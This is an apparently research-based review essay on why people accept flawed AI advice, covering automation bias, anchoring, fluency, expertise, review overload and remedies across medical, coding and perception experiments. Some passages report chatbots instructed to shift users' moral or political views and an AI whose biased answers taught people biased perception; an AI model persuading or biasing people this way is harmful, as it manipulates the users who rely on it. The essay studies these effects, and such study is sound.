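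Justified reliance accounts for much of this. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 78%, higher than the people who saw the explanation. Each claim had only two possible answers, so the table also shows that these people were more likely to agree with the model when it was right (87%) than when it was wrong (65%). Those who caught an error had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. Those who rejected a correct explanation were most often relying on their own knowledge or guessing. One of them wrongly recalled from a tour that Alcatraz had a music room for well-behaved inmates.

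More careful checking would have caught only some of the errors that people missed. People who read the explanation got 35% of the claims right, while those who read the passages got 54% of the same claims right, barely better than tossing a coin. The claims were hard, and the passages sometimes lacked the evidence needed to settle them.

People who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages rather than skipping them to save effort. Yet they scored 43%, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. A wrong verdict may therefore affect how people read the evidence, as automation bias or anchoring would predict. However, each group had only 16 people, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

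The last group read two explanations from the same model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. People no longer did worse than chance on the claims the model had got wrong, so fluent prose alone did not mislead them when they could compare it with an equally fluent argument for the other side. But on the claims the model had got right, accuracy fell from 87% with a single explanation to 73% with two. Because those claims were far more common, the single explanation produced better results overall.

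Whether explanations or passages help more depends on how often the model errs. People did 8 points better with the explanation than with the passages when the explanation was right, and 19 points worse when it was wrong. If people treated all explanations this way, the passages would be better for any model that was wrong more than about 30% of the time. Explanations would be better for a more accurate model, even though people would still accept most of its errors.

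### Physicians and deliberate errors

GPT-3.5 probably made its mistakes on the harder claims, so the two columns of the table differ in the difficulty of the claims as well as the quality of the advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, avoided this problem by inserting errors deliberately. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

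Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

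Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but their study had no group without advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, and all six cases were about equally hard, then the physicians with flawed advice averaged about 62% on the other three. If they would have scored 80% on those three without advice, the errors misled them. But if they would have scored 62% anyway, the errors did them no harm, and the gap came entirely from the other group's gain from correct recommendations.

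The physicians also had good reason to trust the model. Those who received its unaltered recommendations nearly always chose the right diagnosis, and nothing in ordinary use would have led the others to expect errors in half the cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial still shows that 20 hours of training didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice.

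Physicians can also rely on a model too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with their usual resources alone or with a language model as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have distrusted good answers, or they may have prompted the model less skillfully than the researchers did.

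In a trial involving real consultations, physicians who received material prepared by a chatbot probably weren't simply adopting its assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that an automatic classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. The two groups' notes also didn't differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment. But a physician could accept an occasional error without changing the overall pattern of their notes, so the trial is weaker evidence of how well physicians catch mistakes.

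### Counting help and harm separately

Advice can raise a group's average accuracy even as it leads some people to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A rise from 46% to 58% could mean that 12 people in 100 corrected a wrong answer and nobody abandoned a right one, or that 30 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they record each person's answer before and after the advice.

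Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, tested 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis of each question and could then change their answer. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. The table shows results for five of the eight models, as rounded percentages of all responses involving each model.

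| Model | Model's own accuracy | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 23.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 18.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 18.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 12.0 points |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT version) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% | 8.6 points |

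Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 produced almost the same net gain, but people abandoned right answers three times as often with DeepSeek (about three answers out of 81, compared with one out of 80). With counts this small, the difference is probably due to chance. A hospital deciding whether to use a model at all would look mainly at the net gain, but to protect patients whose doctors were right to begin with, it would also need to know how often doctors abandon right answers.

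Averaged over all eight models, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8% of responses. That figure is low partly because more than half of the initial answers were already wrong. Among people who started with the right answer, 10.3% changed to a wrong one when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did so even when the model was right. Among people who started with a wrong answer, 36.4% corrected it when the model was right and 17.4% when the model was wrong.

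People therefore weren't simply copying the model's answers. Some may have changed their minds just because they took a second look at a hard question. Cheng and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the questions without an analysis, so they can't say how often this happened. If people would have abandoned 5.6% of their right answers anyway, a wrong model answer raised that rate by only about five percentage points.

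The researchers are mainly concerned that a model's rhetoric could lead people to a bad decision even when its facts are accurate. They asked participants why they had changed their answers. Of the reasons they coded, they classified 58.9% as showing authority bias, or deferring to the model as an expert source. Deferring was often sensible, because the models were right in 65% of responses, and people would have done better by adopting every model answer than they did by using their own judgment. Participants gave their reasons after learning the correct answers, which may have changed how they remembered their thinking.

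Some of the reasons point to particular wording. One person gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer after fixing on a phrase about the virus disrupting the normal cell cycle. Another did so after reading the model's suggestion that earwax might be causing a patient's undiagnosed hearing loss. But both phrases also contained information, so the wording may not have been what persuaded them. Cheng and colleagues ran a test that varied the wording and kept the facts constant, but its readers were language models, some of them instructed to reason with human biases, so it can't show how people would respond.

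### Longer explanations and more confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the presentation of a model's answer affects people's confidence in it. They showed 179 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now outdated, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words, while others came with a short one of 24 to 34 words or only a sentence stating the model's confidence. The researchers also varied whether the stated confidence was high, medium or low.

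Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone who is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence, and the analysis favored no real difference. On the same measure, the models' internal probabilities scored about 75% to 78%.

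This is fairly good evidence for fluency, broadly defined, as an explanation, since the extra text made answers seem more reliable without making people better at judging them. It doesn't isolate the effect of style, because longer explanations usually also contain more reasons.

The wording had an even clearer effect. People were much less confident in an answer when its wording expressed uncertainty, though the researchers had chosen the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. In a reanalysis of only the responses whose wording happened to match that confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

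Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because knowing that the model is probably wrong doesn't tell someone which of the other answers is right. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. So people accepted wrong answers because they lacked knowledge, and given that, relying on the model was justified. Automation bias can explain little of this, because they could rarely have done better by themselves.

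### Does expertise protect people?

Reviewers may miss errors because they lack the knowledge to catch them, in which case the same explanation should mislead experts less. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, ranging from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with a tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among the public, explanations from a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, although they too deferred more when they saw the advice before making their own judgment. Medical students were more easily misled than experienced physicians.

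Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence. If so, fluency and lack of skill would together lead reviewers to miss errors, and polished reasoning would mislead people mostly when they can't evaluate it. However, the researchers couldn't assign expertise at random, and physicians may also differ from the public in how seriously they take a diagnosis.

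Management consultants, despite their expertise, did worse with AI on a business problem in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues chose the problem because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, handled it badly. The figures in a spreadsheet suggested one conclusion, but interview notes contained details that changed it. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

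Most consultants could solve the problem unaided, so lack of skill can't explain the gap. This makes the experiment better evidence of automation bias than those without an unaided group. Fluency may have contributed, since GPT-4 could write a polished case for the wrong recommendation, but the experiment didn't vary the writing. The consultants may also have expected the model to do well because it performed well on other business tasks. That expectation would have been reasonable in general, but they could have checked the model's answer against the interview notes they were given.

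### What changes when someone points out the bug?

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied code reviewers from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals. Some of the code contained subtle bugs that other contractors had planted. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class model trained to criticize code, each caught substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did.

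The researchers then let reviewers start from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. On code with naturally occurring model errors, their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and raters preferred them in about 60% of comparisons. Reviewers with the critic covered no more of the serious problems than CriticGPT did alone, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so they helped mainly by removing bad comments and rarely by finding bugs the model had missed.

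Reviewers working alone spent a median of around 50 minutes on each piece of code, so they were hardly rushing. McAleese and colleagues attribute their poor results mainly to the fact that they made fewer comments, but also to some reviewers' lack of knowledge of particular code libraries and to bugs that were hard to find. Reviewers may have made fewer comments because they found one real problem and felt that the job was done, but they could equally have looked for more problems and found none.

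One of CriticGPT's comments shows why it is hard to tell whether reviewers miss an error through inattention or lack of knowledge. ChatGPT had written code for the task in which Perry and colleagues asked programmers to open files only from a permitted folder, and it made the same mistake as many of those programmers. CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and explained that an attacker could get around the check with a symbolic link. A reviewer who knew about symbolic links might have needed only the quoted line, while one who had never heard of them could have studied that line and still missed the problem. To find out which matters more, researchers could highlight the faulty line for one group without explaining it, and tell another group about symbolic links without saying where to look.

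The experiment can't show whether the reviewers trusted the code too much because a model had written it. Testing this would require giving other reviewers the same code and telling them a person wrote it.

A critique is also a suggestion, and it can mislead people. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT examine answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When contractors re-rated answers marked flawless without seeing a critique, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Part of the increase presumably comes from real errors that the first contractor had missed. The 24% also covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, which were probably worse than average. But some contractors may have accepted a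 complaint that merely sounded plausible.

Critiques from a model don't always help reviewers. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early critic model didn't significantly improve their accuracy, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

### More code and less human review

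As the volume of model output in a company grows, it may be that nobody looks at it, whereas participants in experiments have to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The developers mainly used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer per month. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

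The number of changes more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

Despite this, the share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-authored changes. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If human reviewers had been catching many serious bugs that now got through, the company should have had to undo more changes. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught those bugs, or the AI-authored code contained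 fewer of them.

But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. If people examine code less closely, they may revert less of it even as more flaws get through. Many flaws also don't stop code from working. The programs in which developers left outdated security settings or weak encryption ran normally, so nobody would have had an obvious reason to undo them. Developers often repair a faulty change without reverting it, and the count of bug fixes included only those by the same author in the same repository. Reverts also don't capture code that works but is hard to maintain. And even if the share of changes that get reverted stays constant, three times as many changes means three times as many reverts.

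The company didn't assign AI use at random, so the study can't isolate the effect of AI on review. The shift doesn't necessarily show carelessness either, because reviewers with twice as much to read have to skim or skip some of it, and an approval without a comment may follow a careful reading. AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get through review. The main problem seems to have been a shortage of time, rather than reviewers trusting a change because an AI wrote it.

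Data from open-source projects are similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations working on AI. The share of changes that a second person reviewed stayed near 80% for changes made without AI assistance and was about 8 percentage points lower, in a typical period, for AI-assisted ones. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may have caused it. Among the heaviest users of automation, the rate was already only about 50% before AI agents came into use, and it later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI in its sample of open-source projects were closed without any explicit review, so reviewers may have had no chance to catch the errors in them. Contributors with little previous involvement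 in a project got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did.

### Will people miss more errors as errors become rarer?

As models improve, reviewers will go longer without seeing a mistake and may stop looking for one. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate. The closest evidence comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

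The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were just rating categories, which shows that people can follow bad advice without fluent prose to persuade them. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that run of successes made them less vigilant. Testing that would require a comparison group that saw some errors from the start.

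Checking less can be a sensible response to a better model. Suppose it takes five minutes to check an answer, and a check catches half of the errors. If one answer in ten is wrong, the reviewer spends 100 minutes on average for each error caught. If one in 200 is wrong, catching an error takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. That much checking may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for meeting notes.

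Lower vigilance doesn't necessarily let more errors through. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer goes from catching half the errors to catching none, the share of answers with an undetected error still falls from 5% to 1%. Even if people then produce three times as many answers, they will have three undetected errors for every five they had before. The danger is greater if the remaining errors are more serious, or if people start using the model for decisions they would previously have made themselves.

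Reviewers could also miss a larger share of errors while staying just as attentive, because the remaining errors may be harder to find. In McAleese and colleagues' test with pairs of solutions, the contractors' accuracy fell as the programming problems got harder. A test of vigilance would therefore have to keep the errors the same and change only the number of correct answers around them. For example, one group could review 50 programs with ten bugs hidden among them, and another could review 500 programs with the same ten bugs.

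## Does it matter when the suggestion is seen, and does its influence last?

Many of the reviewers in these experiments saw the model's answer before working out their own. If that is why they missed errors, an easy remedy would be to answer first and look at the suggestion afterward.

### What the order can reveal

A physician who sees a model's suggestion of "pneumonia" before opening a patient's file may notice the cough and overlook the swollen leg. If the physician has already read the file and written down "blood clot", the suggestion comes too late to affect how they read it. Anchoring predicts that people's final answers will be closer to the suggestion when they see it first, while persuasion by argument predicts that the order will make no difference.

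*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested the effect of order in an experiment without AI advice. Its 312 participants saw an anchor either before or after some background information, then estimated quantities. When the anchor came first, estimates were on average 51% as far from it as the true value was, compared with 68% when it came second. The paper gives the effect size as d = 0.52, although its means and standard deviations imply about 0.8. People who saw the anchor second had seen it more recently, so a fresher memory of it can't explain the result. The early anchor seems to have affected how people interpreted the background information that followed.

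With advice, a gap between the orders is harder to interpret, because people who answer first may also cling to their own answer.

### Physicians who saw the model's opinion first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders among 70 American physicians. They ran the trial between December 2024 and January 2025 with a customized version of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

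In one group, 27 physicians could read the model's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary sources such as Google and medical references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, read the model's analysis, and either revised or kept their answers.

Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The adjusted difference was 3.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the order may have made no difference, or seeing the model first may have helped by several points. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. They also randomized whole sessions of up to five people instead of individuals and describe no adjustment for this, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

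The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a physician would act on. Physicians who saw the model's suggestion first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts (interval 1.1 to 16). But this was one of several secondary outcomes, and the two groups were almost equal at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

Even a clear difference in scores would not have shown anchoring, because the trial measured accuracy, not how close physicians' answers were to the model's. The model alone scored 87% and physicians without it scored 75%, so anything that brought physicians closer to the model would tend to raise their scores, whether they had weighed its reasons or simply copied it. Planting errors in some of the recommendations would help distinguish the two. If physicians anchor on what they see first, a wrong diagnosis from the model should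 lower their accuracy more when they see it before making their own.

The two groups also received different suggestions. Physicians who answered first gave the model their answers along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's view, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the analysis that was meant to be independent included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had received them, and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

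Physicians who went first therefore often got their own ideas back. This could explain why they did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, even if no physician anchored on anything. It also suggests that leaving one's own answer out of the request is a sensible precaution when asking a model for a second opinion.

The skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues is more direct evidence that order matters, because even the physicians deferred more to advice they saw first.

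### Early and late help with an essay

A newer experiment, reported in Zhi, Kumar and Lee's *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), varied when people could use a model during a longer task. The 393 participants imagined they were on a city council and had to write an essay explaining whether to accept a settlement offered by a company that had contaminated the water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and seven documents to draw on, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy.

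A GPT-4o chatbot could answer questions about the documents. One group could use it only in the first third of their time, one only in the last third, one throughout, and one not at all. The early and late groups had the chatbot for equally long, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing.

Whether it was better to use the chatbot from the start or to work alone first depended on how much time people had. With 10 minutes, early access produced the best essays, which scored 3.80 on average for arguments and use of sources, compared with 2.75 for people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who began by working alone tended to write better essays than those with early access, though Zhi and colleagues describe this difference only as a trend. The interaction between timing and available time was significant (p < 0.001).

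Anchoring alone wouldn't produce this reversal. With 10 minutes, people who had to wait for the chatbot spent most of their time working through the documents, so early help probably saved the early group time they needed. With 30 minutes, the early group had 20 minutes left after losing the chatbot, as long as the late group had before getting it. Yet the extra time improved the early group's essays only modestly. They may have felt they already had an adequate answer, which would be early stopping.

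The memory test fits this explanation. Among people with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it, presumably because they had read them less closely. But the experiment scored the quality of the essays, so a low score doesn't show that its writer stayed too close to the chatbot's first answer.

Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end wrote more balanced essays than those who worked alone, and used about as many arguments. Zhi and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which starting alone helped. In one, people's ideas in a creative writing task were less original if they used a model throughout than if they used it only in the second half. In the other, students learned more mathematics from a model's explanations if they had tried the problems first.

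### Pathologists moving toward an estimate

The next experiment used an image-recognition model, not a language model. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with the model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

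The experts' second estimates fell roughly halfway between their own first estimates and the AI's. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the time limit and 0.41 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring that grows stronger under time pressure.

But giving about half the weight to independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. The average error in the experts' estimates also fell when they used the model, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

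Relying more on the model when rushed can be sensible too. If two estimates have independent errors and neither leans systematically high or low, the most accurate average gives the adviser a weight of

own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

Suppose the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as the experts' when they weren't rushed. The best weight for its advice would then be 0.5. Under the time limit, the experts' error rose to 15.3 points, which would raise the best weight to 15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²), or about 0.56. This increase of 0.06 is close to the observed increase of 0.07. The AI's actual error may have been different, but the example shows that unbiased experts could have responded to time pressure in the same way.

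The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They may have recognized much of the bad advice but been unable to disregard it completely.

However, the design exaggerates how well the experts told good advice from bad. Suppose the true figure is 40%, and an expert's first estimate is a careless 60%. Two weeks later, the same expert might look more carefully and say 50% without any help. If the AI's estimate was 42%, the expert would appear to have moved more than halfway toward it. The cases in which the AI was closer to the truth include many poor first estimates like this one, which would have improved anyway. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so they can't separate this improvement from the effect of the advice.

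The same problem affects their measure of automation bias. In 38 of 560 assisted judgments (about 7%), an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI's estimate. Some experts with estimates near the threshold would have crossed it on a second look even without the AI.

The experiment did not vary when people saw the AI's estimate. In the second round, everyone could see it while making their own. A test of anchoring would need another group that judged each image again before seeing the AI's estimate, or one that saw a number they knew to be random.

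### Does working unaided first protect people?

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether doing a task alone first helps people resist bad advice later. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells, and diagnosed an invented disease according to which color was more common. The "AI" advising them was fictitious, and its advice was only a label reading "positive" or "negative". The researchers made the label wrong on every image with one particular mix, 40% of one color and 60% of the other, although the majority was still easy to see.

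In the first experiment, 169 psychology students judged 60 images, ten of which had wrong labels. Students who saw the labels misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten, compared with 0.7 for students who did not. Two more experiments, with 199 and 197 people, added a second phase. The table shows how often people misjudged the images that the AI labeled wrongly, or would have labeled wrongly if it had been on.

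| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Working unaided first didn't protect people, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who had just judged these images correctly 93% of the time made mistakes on 37% of them once the AI's labels appeared, the same error rate as people who had the labels from the start.

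Lack of skill can't explain these errors, and justified reliance on the AI is a poor explanation too. In the third experiment, the AI's labels were right for 75% of the images, while people working alone were right for about 97% of the images that had a correct answer. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. These errors are some of the clearest evidence of automation bias, although a few participants may have assumed that the AI had information about the disease that the instructions left out.

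People also varied widely around these averages. In the group that began unaided, the error rate with the AI averaged 37%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, which is close to the maximum possible for that average. Many people must have followed the wrong labels nearly every time, and many others hardly ever.

The result leaves open whether it helps to answer before seeing the advice. These participants had practiced on other images, but when the AI was on, each image appeared together with its label, so they never had to commit to an answer first. Likewise, a physician who has diagnosed hundreds of patients alone may still be influenced by a suggestion that appears beside the next patient's scan.

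### What people carry over to new cases

If a suggestion affects only the judgment someone is making at the time, the effect should end when the suggestion disappears. If it also affects how they judge new cases without a suggestion, they have learned something, such as a rule or a belief about what is typical. New cases test this better than repeated questions, because someone who is asked the same question twice may just remember their first answer.

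In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was gone. In the second experiment, their error rate fell from 35% to 18%, still well above the 5% among people who never had the AI. In the third, the error rate barely fell.

People also applied the AI's mistake to images they had not seen before. Five images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI judged an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its earlier mistakes, compared with 2.2 among those who hadn't. In the third experiment, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7. Habits of inattention might explain why people kept misjudging the familiar images, but not why they judged the new ones in the direction of the AI's mistakes. The second phase took place in the same session as the first, although Vicente and Matute describe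 the influence as long-term.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured learning while people were still getting advice. Their main experiment also used an image classifier. Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the researchers had trained the AI on slightly biased human judgments, and it answered "more sad" about 65% of the time.

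When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 32.7% of the time. In a separate experiment without any advice, people given the chance to reconsider changed their answer about 4% of the time, so most of the changes were due to the AI. But those changes could reflect anchoring, deference or sensible updating.

The answers people gave before seeing the AI's response are more informative. Before the AI was introduced, they judged 49.9% of the sets of faces as more sad. That figure averaged 56.3% over 300 rounds with the AI and was 61.4% in the last block. Anchoring on the AI's answer can't explain this, because people had not yet seen its answer for that set. They had apparently learned from earlier rounds to see faces as sadder, or to say "sad" when unsure.

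The researchers also varied whether the answers came from the AI or from other people, and where participants believed the answers came from. Each version had 50 participants.

| Actual source | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Judged "more sad" before seeing the other answer, first and last blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% and 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% and 55.3% |
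| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% and 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant change |

People deferred to the answers much more often when they thought an AI had produced them, even when humans had. But they learned the most bias when the answers came from an AI and were labelled that way. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI can be rational if people think it is better at the task, even though it makes them less accurate here.

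The same kind of learning can also improve people's judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right, then saw estimates from simple algorithms. With an accurate algorithm, the average error of their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by about two points. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the measured influence of the two was about equal.

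Glickman and Sharot did not test people after the AI had been switched off for a while, and they say it is still unknown how long the bias lasts.

### Days and weeks later

Studies of writing assistants provide even less evidence about how long the influence lasts. In the experiments with slanted assistants, researchers surveyed people soon after they finished writing. A brief search found no study that measured opinions again days or weeks after people wrote with a language model.

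*Deflecting the Value Compass* comes closest, because it measured people's values again one task later. Its 200 participants wrote advice about three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city where their partner didn't want to live. After each, they filled in a questionnaire about what matters to them. On the second dilemma only, 150 of them talked with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash before writing. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

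Right after writing the second piece of advice, people who had talked with a model gave personal goals, such as achievement, more priority relative to social goals than people who had read the summary did (d = 0.37 to 0.51, depending on the model). The difference was close to zero after the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

The conversation may therefore have changed which values people had in mind without changing how much they cared about them. But the last questionnaire also followed a new dilemma, which could have brought other values to mind. With only 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small lasting effect.

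Chatbots designed to persuade can have longer-lasting effects. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, people talked for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments. The change was still there two weeks later, while neutral conversations had no effect. In the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, the slanted chatbot's influence was also detectable for weeks before it faded. An influence confined to the moment of judgment couldn't last this long, so people must have learned something or changed their minds.

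The reverse inference is weaker. An opinion may return to where it started because it never really changed, but also because the person forgot a good argument or heard new ones from other people.

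## Do warnings, incentives or required reasons weaken the effect?

Researchers have tried several remedies, including having people answer before they see advice. The results also help to explain why people follow flawed suggestions, because each remedy should work best if it addresses the actual cause. If people don't realize a suggestion might be flawed, a warning should help. If they know this but are saving effort, rewarding them for taking more care or making them think before they can continue should help. If they can't tell good content from bad, none of these remedies should do much. A failed remedy is weaker evidence than a successful one, since people may have skimmed the warning or found the reward too small to bother with.

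### Warnings and source labels

Warnings have done little to weaken the effect so far. Telling people that a writing assistant was slanted did not noticeably reduce the shift in their opinions, and telling them that AI exaggerates political views did not stop them approving exaggerated drafts. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), every student saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. Half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, yet nearly a third of the students who only had to accept or reject each one accepted them all. The note did not prevent this, but because every group saw it, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

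A label naming a text's author is a subtler cue. If people defer to AI as an authority, they should trust a text more when they think a model wrote it. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 505 people in the United States. Each person read 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. The researchers showed every group the same comments and changed only what they told each group about the author. The table gives average ratings on five-point scales.

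| Stated author | Trust in the commenter | How logical the fallacious comments seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

People rated the sound comments about equally logical under every label, so the labels mattered mainly when the reasoning was bad. Those who thought a human was the main author also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests they read less critically.

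The AI label made little difference compared with no label, but the human labels made people more lenient. So marking text as AI-written may not make readers more careful than leaving it unmarked. However, people who saw no label may have assumed that AI was involved.

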